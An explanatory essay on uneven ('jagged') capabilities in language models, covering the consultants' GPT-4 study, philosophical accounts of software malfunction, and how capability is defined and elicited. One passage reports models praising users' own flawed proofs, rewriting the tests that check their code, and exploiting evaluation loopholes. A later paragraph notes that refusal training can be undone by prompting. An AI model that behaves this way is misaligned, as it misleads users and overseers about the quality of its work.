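# Uneven capabilities in language models, and how to tell a lack of competence from a malfunction or a mismatch with the task

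## Uneven capability profiles and three explanations of a failure

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, solve some problems that very few people can solve and fail at others that most people find easy. Researchers call this an uneven, or "jagged", capability profile, meaning that the models' strengths and weaknesses across tasks differ markedly from people's. A person who can prove hard theorems can nearly always count the letters in a word, but a language model's ability to prove them is poor evidence that it can count letters.

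When a language model fails at an easy task, people may quickly conclude that it never had the ability, that something in it broke, or that the question was bad. Each explanation needs different evidence, and weighing them takes some knowledge of how a language model works.

### What a language model is

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are sometimes whole words and often parts of words. The model is a neural network, a long chain of mathematical operations whose results depend on numbers called weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had about 175 billion of them. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Jagged Intelligence*, a Yale Review essay on the limits of these systems, gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". A good model gives "deserved" or "expected" a high probability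 here and "grapes" a very low one.

During training, a separate program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. The penalty for one prediction is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token, and it doesn't depend on whether the text is true. The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, so confident misses are penalized much more heavily.

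Developers then train the model further. Human workers pick the best of several answers to the same request, and the developers use those choices to shift the model's weights towards answers that people prefer. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answers instead. The model produces several answers to one problem, the program scores them against fixed rules, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, acquired much of its reasoning ability this way, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Both methods strengthen whatever scores well, which is not always what the developers intended.

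To produce an answer, software picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This is called sampling, and it usually involves chance, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in one attempt out of five, and the attempts are independent. There is a 51% chance that three attempts will all fail, and an 89% chance that ten attempts will include at least one success. Someone who judges the model by those three failures or by one success could draw the wrong conclusion. Performance is what a system does on a given occasion, while competence is the underlying capacity, which performance may or may not reveal.

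Most people use a language model through a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory and sets its limits. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's list of what goes in alongside a user's request: task descriptions, worked examples, retrieved documents, tools and a record of what has happened so far. The harness can affect performance considerably. In *GameDevBench* (2026), a test in which models do programming work on video games, the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, solved 34.7% of the hard tasks when it had no way to see the game running and 46.0% when it had screenshots and video.

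*GameDevBench* is a benchmark, a set of test items meant to measure a particular capability. Most benchmarks summarize results as accuracy, the share of items answered correctly, and most claims that a model is good or bad at something are based on such a figure.

### Where the word "jagged" comes from

The word "jagged" came into the field from a study of management consultants, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues. It appeared as a working paper in September 2023, and the journal *Organization Science* published it in March 2026. The study reports an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level. Each consultant first did a task without help, to establish a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to work with no AI, with a tool based on GPT-4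 (OpenAI's best model at the time), or with the same tool and a short overview of how to write prompts for it.

In one arm of the study, 385 consultants worked through 18 tasks involved in inventing and launching a product. The researchers described these tasks as inside the frontier, meaning that GPT-4 could do them well. Consultants given GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked about 25% faster than those without it, and graders rated their work about 32% higher. (Older summaries, such as MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*, give "as much as 40%".) Consultants in the lower half at baseline improved by 31%, compared with 11% for those in the upper half.

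The other 373 consultants got a single brand strategy case, which the researchers had chosen to fall outside the frontier. To solve it, a consultant had to reconcile a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes. According to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed the decisive point in the interviews, and consultants who relied on its analysis reached the wrong conclusion.

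| Condition | Correct answer | Mean score for coherence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.86 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.90 |
| GPT-4 and prompt overview | 60.0% | 7.33 |

Across both groups with GPT-4, consultants were right about 65% of the time, 19 percentage points below the control group. Dell'Acqua and colleagues write "19% less likely" in their abstract, but the relative drop is nearer 23%. The GPT-4 users' answers were more coherent on average than the control group's, so readers could not have detected the lower accuracy from the quality of the writing. The group given the prompt overview was the least accurate, but each group had about 120 people, so the difference between the two AI groups may be due to chance.

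The experiment provides limited evidence about language models. A single case chosen for its difficulty can show that such tasks exist and can lead skilled people into mistakes, but not how common they are. The experiment also measured people using GPT-4, not the model alone, so each wrong answer reflects both an error by GPT-4 and a consultant's decision to trust it. The study did establish that GPT-4 can succeed at one task and fail at another that looks equally hard to an experienced professional.

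Karpathy gave the word its present, broader sense. On 25 July 2024 he posted a note on "jagged intelligence", the "strange, unintuitive" fact that the best models solved complex mathematical problems but struggled with "very dumb problems". His example was the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, which a model had got wrong two days before. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reconstructed the exchange that followed. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultants' study, replied within three minutes that "jagged frontier" was already in print. Karpathy acknowledged that he might have come across it, and O'Toole thinks he probably had.

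The two phrases have slightly different meanings. The frontier of 2023 separates tasks where AI helps a worker from tasks where it does harm, while Karpathy was writing about the model alone. His full note, reposted in *Jagged Intelligence*, bases the idea on a comparison with people, in whom he says knowledge and problem-solving ability are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. Researchers have since proposed ways to measure how far models depart from this pattern.

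Karpathy's own examples have dated. One was counting the letter "r" in "barrier" (the model answered two), but in 2026 Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing's *Sign of the future* that mathematics and counting letters had become trivial for AI. He was reviewing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which impressed him, yet he still described the frontier as jagged. Stanford HAI's *AI Index* reports two newer results. Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score of 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. On a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model was right 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people. The *AI Index* does not present these as results of one model, and developers have since released stronger models, so the results describe the field around the start of 2026 better than they describe any single system.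 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, lists other weaknesses from the same period: counting the objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space, and recovering from small mistakes in long tasks.

### Three explanations, and a fourth possibility

Three people can fail to get what they want from a pocket calculator for quite different reasons. The first wants a logarithm, but the calculator has no logarithm key. The second types 7 + 5 and gets 5 because the 7 key is stuck. The third asks a working calculator for a poem.

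The calculator without the logarithm key lacks the competence. Every calculator of that design has the same gap, so repair won't help. But if it has a square-root key, a user can still approximate the natural logarithm of 2 by entering 2, pressing the square-root key ten times, subtracting 1 and multiplying by 1,024. The result is about 0.6934, and the correct value is about 0.6931. Whether this calculator "can" do logarithms therefore depends on what the user knows and how much of the work they do. The same problem often arises with language models, since a better prompt or harness may bring out an ability that a plain question does not.

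The stuck key is a malfunction in the general sense that an artefact does not work as it should, though philosophers have drawn up stricter definitions. If another copy of the same design gives 12, that is a good sign of a malfunction. For a language model, the comparison would be between a faulty deployment and a sound one that runs the same weights.

The request for a poem is a task mismatch, a failure that comes from how someone chose, posed, limited or marked the task. Mismatches are seldom so obvious with language models, because companies sell them as general-purpose tools. They tend to lie in the conditions of a test, where they are harder to notice. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) separates missing answers from wrong ones, which an accuracy score combines. On a set of mathematics problems with an output limit of 2,048 tokens, Alibaba's Qwen models reached the limit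 before giving an answer in 49 of 450 attempts, and DeepSeek's models did so in 5 of 300. Raising DeepSeek's limit to 8,192 tokens eliminated all five cases. A marker who saw only the scores at the lower limit would have attributed these failures to bad mathematics.

A wrong answer often has several possible explanations. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems, and The Yale Review reprints one of the results: Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is still 190. All the models they tested in 2025 did substantially worse on such variations than on the originals. The models may have lacked the competence to tell which facts matter. Or, because school problems rarely contain numbers that aren't needed, the models may have lost points for sensibly assuming that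 every number mattered. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. It would help to give the same problems to schoolchildren, or to warn the model that some details may be irrelevant and see whether the errors go away.

A fourth possibility is that the system can do the task but does something else. For example, a chatbot might find the mistake in a proof when the user presents it as a stranger's work, but praise the same proof when the user presents it as their own. Similarly, a model told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations and to distinguish a test from real use. Such behaviour is unsurprising in models trained by reward, because training strengthens praise and altered tests if they score well. It would be wrong to call this a lack of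 competence, and whether it counts as a malfunction depends on what the system was supposed to do.

### Which thing is judged, and against what standard

Before applying any of these explanations to a real case, we need to answer two questions. The first is what exactly is being judged. "ChatGPT got it wrong" may refer to the weights, to the served system (the weights together with the machines and software that run them) or to the product the customer uses. Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode, at the time he wrote, ran on a much older and weaker model than users might expect. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, it gave April 2024. Someone who tested OpenAI's technology through voice mode would have learned about that older model and the decision to use it in the product, but very little about the company's best weights. Similarly, an error in the serving software can spoil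 the answers even when the weights are unchanged.

The other question is what counts as success. A calculator comes with a manual that specifies what it is supposed to do, but language models come with nothing so exact. Dell'Acqua and colleagues complained that developers gave no guidance on how best to use these systems, so users had to find out by trial and error. Without a specification, people fall back on other standards, such as what an average person can do, what the advertising promised, or what the same model managed last week, and a model can succeed by one standard and fail by another. Even Karpathy's example needs a standard, because 9.9 is bigger than 9.11 as a decimal, but version 9.11 of a program is later than version 9.9. The model's answer was an error because most people who ask which number is bigger mean decimals.

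Loose use of the word "malfunction" obscures why a system failed. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society at large, and they count both unreliable output and the loss of human control over a system as malfunctions. This classification works for policymakers, but it doesn't distinguish between a system that has broken, one that was never able to do the job, and one that did what its training had rewarded.

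The people who run these systems need to know which explanation applies, because the remedies differ. Engineers can repair a fault, often by going back to an earlier version of the software. A gap in competence calls for more training or for keeping the model away from the task, and restarting the server won't help. A bad test needs correcting, and a developer who trains a model to do well on it before then may teach the model the test's mistakes. If a model can do the task but does something else, more skill could make the problem worse, since a model that programs better is also better at rewriting the tests that check its code.

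## When an artefact malfunctions, and whether software can

A stuck calculator key is an easy case of malfunction, because the key used to work and the same key on other calculators still does. Software is a harder case, because a program that multiplies wrongly has done so since someone wrote it, and every other copy makes the same mistake. Some philosophers have concluded that software can't malfunction, and that what people call a malfunction is always an error by its designers or a fault in the hardware. Their argument is better than it sounds, but it doesn't apply well to language models.

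### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

Turing (1950) distinguished two kinds of error when he answered the claim that machines can't make mistakes. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave in a way its designers didn't intend. An error of conclusion occurs when the machine's output, read as a statement, is false. Abstract machines are mathematical fictions with no parts to wear out, so by definition they can't make errors of functioning. They can still make errors of conclusion, and Turing gave the example of a machine that only types "0 = 1" over and over.

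Errors of conclusion depend on how someone interprets the output. The same marks are a false equation to someone reading them as arithmetic and good output to an engineer testing the typewriter.

Turing's less perverse example was a machine that draws conclusions by induction, generalizing from past cases. Such a method will sometimes give wrong results even when the machine is working properly. He gave the example of English children, most of whom decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. Language models learn from examples, so his point about induction applies to them more directly than much of the later literature on faulty software does.

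In his imitation game, a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation. Flawless arithmetic would give it away, so a well-programmed machine would deliberately get some sums wrong. He thought a mechanical fault would probably show up as a badly chosen kind of mistake. Since the machine is meant to get some sums wrong, a long run of correct ones might also be a sign of a fault.

### What makes a thing defective

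Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) argues that a thing's function comes from its history. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts pumped it and their owners survived to have offspring. The rival view, that function depends on what a thing does or can do now, makes it hard to say what a heart that can't pump is failing to do. Millikan thought this a serious weakness, because members of any category named for a function "can always be defective". Programs have functions, so if she is right about everything that has one, programs can be defective too.

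Millikan's claim assumes that a broken brake is still a brake. Jespersen and Carrara (2011), in *Two Conceptions of Technical Malfunction*, distinguish two readings of the phrase "a malfunctioning F". On the first, which Millikan needs, the thing is still an F, while on the second it isn't, much as a forged banknote isn't a banknote.

Maarten Franssen gave a different account in 2006, which Floridi, Fresco and Primiero quote and then try to improve in *On malfunctioning software* (2015). On his account, calling something a malfunctioning K means that it has features that give anyone who wants the result of K-ing a reason not to use it for that. This covers both a blunt saw and a saw that gives electric shocks. But it is too broad, because exhaust fumes are a reason not to drive, yet few people would say that an ordinary petrol car is malfunctioning. Requiring a decisive reason doesn't solve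 the problem, because a car with a horrible squeal then wouldn't count as malfunctioning as long as it was still worth driving. Floridi and colleagues instead based the distinction on whether anyone could have avoided the bad effect.

### Dysfunction and misfunction

They distinguish a type, meaning a design, from an instance, meaning one particular thing of that design. (They call an instance a "token", which is unrelated to the tokens a language model reads.) Under their first definition, which applies only to instances, an instance dysfunctions if and only if it performs its function less reliably or less effectively than one justifiably expects of instances of its type.

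A starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable because it usually starts the car but fails whenever the gap lines up with the flywheel. An old, cracked windscreen wiper is ineffective because it moves every time but cleans badly. A cheap dart gun that often misses is neither unreliable nor ineffective if it hits as often as other guns of its type, because nobody could justifiably expect more of it. Those other guns have to be sound, or a broken gun would pass just by matching other broken ones.

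The definition concerns capacity, so a single result doesn't settle whether an artefact is dysfunctional. An anti-aircraft missile in perfect working order may still miss. An artefact also isn't dysfunctional because it fails at something other than its function, as when a telephone can't hold a door open.

Whether a badly designed artefact dysfunctions depends on which type it is compared with. Suppose a company sells a ballpoint pen that hardly writes on most kinds of paper. Compared with others of the same model, no single pen dysfunctions, since each behaves "as well as one can expect for that type, namely, badly". But one could also compare the product with ballpoint pens in general and call it dysfunctional as a member of that wider type.

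A thing can also do its job and cause trouble on the side. Olympus once recalled some film cameras that took perfectly good pictures but could overheat and burn the user. Floridi and colleagues call this misfunction and define it twice:

- An instance misfunctions if and only if using it produces some specific side effect, the side effect is a reason not to use it, and normal instances of the same type don't produce it.
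- A type misfunctions if and only if using its instances typically produces some specific side effect, the side effect is a reason not to use them, and there are in principle comparable types with the same function that don't produce it.

If one camera overheats and others of the same model don't, a component has probably failed. If they all overheat, the model itself misfunctions, and repairing individual cameras won't solve the problem.

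The last condition in the second definition deals with the polluting car. Burning petrol unavoidably produces fumes, so the fumes are not a misfunction as long as drivers have no comparable alternative that they could adopt without extraordinary effort. Floridi and colleagues noted in 2015 that low-emission vehicles were making it harder to claim that drivers had no such alternative. On their account, a car design can come to misfunction because an alternative has appeared, even if the car itself has not changed.

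Floridi and colleagues argue against replacing the concept of misfunction with a broader definition of function, such as saying that a camera's function is to take pictures without burning anyone. They say the list of such conditions would never end, because the camera must also not smoke, smell, or interfere with other appliances. They instead treat these conditions as constraints on how the camera does its job. This is convincing for cameras but less so for a chatbot, whose developer may well include avoiding harm in its statement of what the product is for.

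### Why a copy of a program might never malfunction

An instance of software is one copy, such as the video-call program installed on somebody's laptop. By these definitions, the copy would dysfunction if it did its job worse than one may expect of its type. But every copy consists of the same instructions, so on sound hardware every copy does the same thing, and none can do worse than the others. If a scratched disc or an overheated processor makes one copy behave differently, the fault lies in the disc or the processor. Floridi and colleagues conclude that Millikan was wrong, because programs have functions but no copy of a program can be defective.

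In their example, a programmer means to write a program that calculates *x* × *y*, but by accident writes one that calculates *x* + *y*. Given 3 and 5, it returns 8 instead of 15. So does every other copy. Judged by the instructions it contains, the program is flawless, since it adds correctly every time. The error happened once, at the keyboard, and it is the programmer's. In Turing's terms the program makes errors of conclusion and no errors of functioning, and it makes errors of conclusion only for someone who reads its output as a product. (A tester who tried it on 2 and 2, or on 0 and 0, would have noticed nothing, since these are the only pairs of whole numbers with the same sum and product.)

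Now suppose that the programmer correctly wrote *x* × *y*, but that the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the processor, turned it into *x* + *y*. Neither the programmer nor the hardware is at fault. Floridi and colleagues attribute this failure to the compiler and add that a compiler is software too. All its copies mistranslate in the same way, so the error goes back to the people who designed it. (A compiler fault at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, spoiled some of Claude's answers in 2025.)

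Floridi and colleagues treat side effects in the same way. In 2008 the makers of the online game *EVE Online* released an update that used a file called boot.ini, the same name as the operating system's start-up file. Several thousand computers would no longer start. Every copy of the update had the same flaw, so no single copy could count as misfunctioning compared with the others. A type of software can misfunction, but only in comparison with another type. If Microsoft Word restarted whenever a user switched to a right-to-left language and indented the text, and a rival word processor didn't, then Word would misfunction in this loose sense. Floridi and colleagues doubt that even this is a genuine malfunction, because the cause is always an error in the design or the specification.

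Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, extends the argument to hardware. An AND-gate is a circuit that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If its sensitivity drifts until it outputs 1 when either input is 1, it behaves like an OR-gate. Dewhurst allows that the component is malfunctioning but denies that it computes wrongly. He argues that it now computes OR correctly, because the only rule a circuit can follow is the one in its physical structure. He accepts that, on this view, nothing ever miscomputes. A user then learns nothing from being told that a machine computes correctly, because whatever the machine does becomes the rule.

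All these philosophers agree that something is wrong with the program that adds, but they disagree about which standard a program must fail to count as malfunctioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes a computer system as a series of levels, from the customer's intention through the specification, algorithm, source code and machine code to the physical execution. Each level sets out what the level below it has to achieve. The entry follows the philosopher Raymond Turner in holding that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact", and that a system malfunctions when its behaviour is inconsistent with its specification. The adding program malfunctions by that definition. Floridi and colleagues conclude that it does not, because they judge a copy by its code.

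Sorting errors by level is useful whichever word one prefers. In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) had already classified the errors of conventional computers by level, and argued that malfunction, as philosophers of artefacts use the word, is only one kind of error. Petricek (2017), in *Miscomputation in software*, restates part of their scheme as slips, failures and mistakes. If the programmer hit the wrong key, the plus sign is a slip. If the programmer knew that multiplication is repeated addition but expressed that idea badly in code, it is a failure. If the specification said "sum" where the customer wanted a product, it is a mistake. The output is 8 in each case, and only someone who knew how the program was specified and written could tell which kind of error produced it.

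### The reply from how people build and run software

In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, De Haas and Houkes (2025) argue that the case against software malfunction rests on two assumptions. The first, "complete control", is that engineers completely control what the machine does through the software they write. The second, "self-containedness", is that software is a complete unit in itself. They reject the first because software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and the second because many people and processes now come between writing a program and running it. A digital product's performance may therefore vary, often for the worse, without any hardware failure or design error.

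The second objection is stronger. A fault that nobody could have found may still be a fault in the design, even if it may be unfair to blame the designers for it. But if copies of the same program behave differently on machines that work properly, the first step of the 2015 argument fails. The *EVE Online* update comes close to an example. It did its damage by conflicting with a file that belonged to the operating system, so nobody could have predicted the harm from the update's code alone.

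Petricek recounts a disaster that is even harder to attribute to either design or hardware. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in less than 45 minutes. The company had removed an old routine from its trading software and reused its flag, a kind of switch, to trigger a new one. It installed the new version on every server except one, then turned on the flag. The updated servers ran the new routine, but the remaining server ran the old one, and the system sent out millions of erroneous trades.

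No hardware failed here, and both versions of the software ran as written. A defender of the 2015 argument could call the incomplete installation a design error, but if "design" includes every decision about installing and running a program, the claim that all such failures are design errors becomes true by definition. The defender could instead say that the odd server ran a different type of software, not a bad instance of the new type. That is correct about the file on the server, but the server was also a working part of Knight's trading system, and it did far worse than the others doing the same job, which fits the definition of dysfunction very well.

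Understanding Software's *Publication* (2025), a summary on the two philosophers' project site, adds that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it. In Knight's case the sequence of events is clear enough, but it remains open which step to call the failure.

A language model's weights correspond to the file, and a deployment corresponds to the server in use. The 2015 argument applies to the weights, because two exact copies contain the same numbers and so neither can be a defective copy of the other. Two deployments of those weights can differ in their machines, compilers and settings, and one can do worse than the other, so a deployment can dysfunction even if a copy of the weights can't.

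### When nobody wrote the rule

In the multiplication example, someone wrote the wrong instruction, and a reader of the code could find it. Suppose instead that a model has learned multiplication from examples and answers 8 when asked for 3 × 5. The software adjusted the model's weights as it should during training and calculates with them as it should now, so there is no plus sign in the code to correct. Turing's remark about induction describes this case. The method can produce an error of conclusion even though every part of the machine works and nobody made an identifiable mistake in designing it.

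The function of the weights is also less clear. Millikan allows for derived functions, which an item gets from the function of whatever produced it. The training program's function is to lower the penalty for bad predictions, so the weights might inherit the function of predicting text. But a company runs that program to sell an assistant, and one could just as well trace the weights' function back to that purpose. A wrong answer that faithfully imitates mistakes in the training text fulfils the function of predicting text but not that of serving as an assistant.

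In Petricek's paper, a classroom dialogue, the pupils argue over a real case of this kind. In January 2016, Google Translate began to render "Russia" as "Mordor", the villain's land in *The Lord of the Rings*, when translating from Ukrainian into Russian. It also rendered the name of Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, as "sad little horse". It had learned these translations from how some Ukrainians wrote after Russia annexed Crimea. Tau, a pupil who believes in proving programs correct, denies that this was a real error, because the system followed the specification of its learning algorithm. Omega replies that the actual specification must have been to translate well and accurately, which Tau calls "more of a marketing slogan than a specification".

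The teacher then asks what Google's engineers did about the problem, and a pupil called Alpha imagines two possible repairs. Another pupil, Beta, says that if Google removed the offending texts from the training data, the program was sound but had received bad input, whereas if Google changed the algorithm, the program contained a mistake. Epsilon rightly finds it strange that the verdict should depend on what Google did afterwards. The translation was equally bad either way, and Google might have picked whichever repair was cheaper. Treating training data as input is also awkward when the developer chooses the data and much of the system's behaviour comes from it. Beta concedes that the data would need a specification too. Even that might not have helped because, as Epsilon points out, nobody knew that the specification had to exclude "Mordor" until the word appeared.

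Developers can make excuses more easily when their software has no clear specification. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that software developers escaped blame by calling their errors "bugs", as if nobody could prevent them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, argues that machine learning makes this excuse more plausible. Some error is inherent in a statistical method. Experts are suspicious of a model with 100% accuracy, because it probably fits its training examples too closely and will do badly on new ones. Many would call misclassification a feature of machine learning rather than a bug.

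To show when the excuse stops applying, Cooper and colleagues imagine a program for detecting skin cancer that is 94% accurate in tests. When it gets one patient wrong, its developers can say that they expected about six errors in every hundred, and the error is then not a malfunction, just as a sound missile's miss is not. But if accuracy falls well below 94% once the program is in use, perhaps because the new patients differ from those in the tests, calling that a bug may hide somebody's negligence.

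Only a large number of cases will distinguish the two situations. Five errors among the first 50 patients mean an accuracy of 90%, but a program that was still 94% accurate would make five or more errors about 18% of the time. A hundred errors among 1,000 patients also mean 90%, but a program that was still 94% accurate would practically never make that many.

Cooper and colleagues also observe that errors once thought unavoidable can come to count as carelessness when debugging tools improve. The same point applied to the polluting car, and it applies with more force to language models because developers release new ones so often. A weakness that every model has this year may be absent from a comparable model next year. The older model would then meet Floridi and colleagues' condition that the bad effect is avoidable.

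### One wrong answer under several standards

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for 47 × 86 and gets 4,032 instead of 4,042. For simplicity, assume that each digit is one token. Assume also that the network gave the correct third digit, 4, a probability of 0.7 and the wrong digit, 3, a probability of 0.2, and that sampling happened to pick the 3.

| Standard | Verdict on the answer 4,032 |
| --- | --- |
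| The software's own instructions | No error. It computed the probabilities correctly and picked a token by chance, as its instructions require. |
| The training objective of predicting text | No clear verdict. A probability of 0.7 for the correct digit brings a penalty of about 0.36, and there is no pass mark. |
| A training reward for correct answers | Failure. The checking program would reject the answer. |
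| The developer's stated intentions | Failure if the developer promises reliable arithmetic, but not if it tells users to do exact sums with a calculator. |
| The user's expectations | Failure, if the user may justifiably expect what a pocket calculator delivers. |
| Other deployments of the same weights | Unknown until someone compares error rates. |

The developer's documents are less of a fixed standard than they seem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, engineers change a system that doesn't match its specification, but when a description doesn't match the system, they change the description. A developer that finds its model multiplying badly can retrain the model or add a warning to the documentation. If it regularly adds warnings instead of retraining, its documents are descriptions, and the model can hardly violate them.

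Floridi and colleagues define dysfunction partly by what users can "justifiably" expect, but leave a full account of that word for later. This matters little for starter motors, since mechanics know roughly how often a sound motor works. Someone who asks a chatbot to multiply may be relying on an advertisement, on experience with calculators, or on a similar sum the chatbot got right the day before, and these don't all justify the same expectation.

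Comparing deployments avoids most of this trouble. If one deployment gets such multiplication problems right 95% of the time and another, with the same weights and settings, only 60% of the time on the same questions, the second is dysfunctional. Engineers can establish that without deciding whether the model ought to be good at multiplication.

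## What it takes for a model to have a capability

Comparing deployments can reveal that one multiplies worse than the others. But if every deployment of the same weights gets 47 × 86 wrong, we can't tell from the comparison whether the model can multiply at all. A single answer, right or wrong, isn't enough to tell either.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). A speaker's competence is her knowledge of her language, and her performance is what she says. A tired speaker may say "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", although she knows that "keys" takes "are" and would notice the mistake if she heard a recording. A linguist who treated every slip as part of her grammar would describe her language incorrectly.

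In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf use two students to show that performance can overstate or understate competence. One passes a test by cheating, without knowing the material, while the other knows it but fails from anxiety. Because some people object to saying that a model "knows" things, they define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions.

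Language models have often done well on tests without using the capability being tested, as a cheating student does. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, cite BERT, an early Google model that scored well at judging whether one statement follows from another. It relied largely on shortcuts, such as answering yes when the statements shared enough words, and it did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. They also cite evidence that GPT-4 had memorized most of a well-known set of cause-and-effect questions, so its high score on that set was weak evidence of causal reasoning.

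Some cases resemble the anxious student's. In 2022 researchers reported that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the test items. Millière and Rathkopf recount that when he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

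The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that anyone comparing people with machines should separate competence from performance. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates his point with a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she doesn't understand the question's wording. Harding and Sharadin draw on Firestone to argue that the same test conditions may hold back one subject more than another, so identical conditions don't guarantee a fair comparison. But an evaluator who adjusts the conditions for each model needs a way to tell legitimate help from doing the model's work for it.

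### Succeeding when it tries

On a simple account of capability, a model can do X if it reliably does X under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most people in machine learning use the word this way, and they show what it leaves out with an imaginary man called Kevin. Kevin sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, but he does it by separating well-preserved vases from worn ones, and in this collection the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. He reliably gets the right result without being able to detect forgeries. Similarly, a model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding.

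Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition from an old philosophical analysis of human ability, which says that a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. In their version, a model can do X if and only if, under some background conditions, its outputs across the relevant questions reliably succeed at X when the best explanation of those outputs is that the model is aiming at X. By "model" they mean the weights and the network's design. The prompt, the sampling method and any filters are background conditions.

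"Trying" in this sense doesn't require intentions or effort. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing for it by changing the input in two ways. If the model is trying to add 23 and 34, its answer should change when the evaluator replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when the evaluator asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. The model that was told to output 57 fails the first check. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, even if it happened to pick 57 the first time. A model that answers 56 for every wording of 23 + 34, and 57 for 24 + 34, passes both checks, so it is trying to add and making a mistake.

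To evaluate a model this way, researchers decide in advance what counts as an attempt, then run many questions under several sets of conditions. They discard the outputs that aren't attempts and calculate how often the rest succeed. If the model succeeds reliably under any one set of conditions, it has the capability. Harding and Sharadin warn that the result means less if the model attempted only a narrow range of questions.

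An evaluator using this test can also mistake a bad attempt for no attempt. Suppose a model answers 57 to both 23 + 34 and 24 + 34. It may be trying to add and making a mistake, but its answer didn't change when it should have, so the evaluator would discard it. Discarding such errors makes the model's success rate look better than it is. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone can't always show what a model was trying to do, and suggest evaluators may have to examine its internal computations.

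Harding and Sharadin don't set a fixed threshold for how reliably a model must succeed, because the right threshold depends on the capability and its use. They do rule out success by pure luck. A program that picks every token at random will eventually produce a proof of any theorem, but it doesn't have the capability to prove theorems. For a harmful capability, such as writing hate speech, a single success may be enough to cause concern. A useful claim about a capability therefore includes how often the model succeeds and under what conditions.

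### What elicitation can show

Elicitation is the effort to bring out what a model can do, through better prompts, examples, tools or further training. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires success under only *some* conditions, so reliable success with one good prompt is strong evidence that the model has the capability. Failure with ten prompts leaves open whether an eleventh would work, so the strength of a claim that a model can't do something depends on how thorough the elicitation was.

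Harding and Sharadin distinguish two ways a prompt can help. Worked examples can show the model which task to attempt, while asking it to reason step by step makes success more likely once it attempts the task. A prompt that contains the answer doesn't elicit a capability. If the model is only copying, its output will stay the same when the evaluator changes the question but not the supplied answer.

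They also separate what a model can do from what a person can do with it. Someone who knows the square-root trick can find logarithms using a calculator that has no logarithm key, but it doesn't follow that the calculator can find them.

Further training is harder to interpret because changing the weights, strictly speaking, produces a different model. Harding and Sharadin still treat it as indirect evidence that the original model had the ability if the model succeeds after only a little extra training compared with what it needed originally. They suggest measuring how hard the ability is to elicit by the amount of computing required. If the model needs long extra training, its success may only show that it can learn the task.

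Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it much less likely to attempt the task, but usually doesn't make it much worse at the task when it does try. The right prompt or a little more training often brings the behaviour back.

### Objections from the philosophy of ability

Philosophers have been producing counterexamples to the "would if she tried" analysis since the 1950s. Some concern people who can't bring themselves to try. A man terrified of spiders might easily pick one up if he tried, but his terror keeps him from trying, and it is odd to say that he can do it. Harding and Sharadin raise a similar problem for their own account. If training ensured that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, the model would seem to have lost the ability, but it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried.

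In other cases, trying to do something interferes with doing it. Harding and Sharadin mention a dancer who becomes so nervous when she tries to dance that she only flails.

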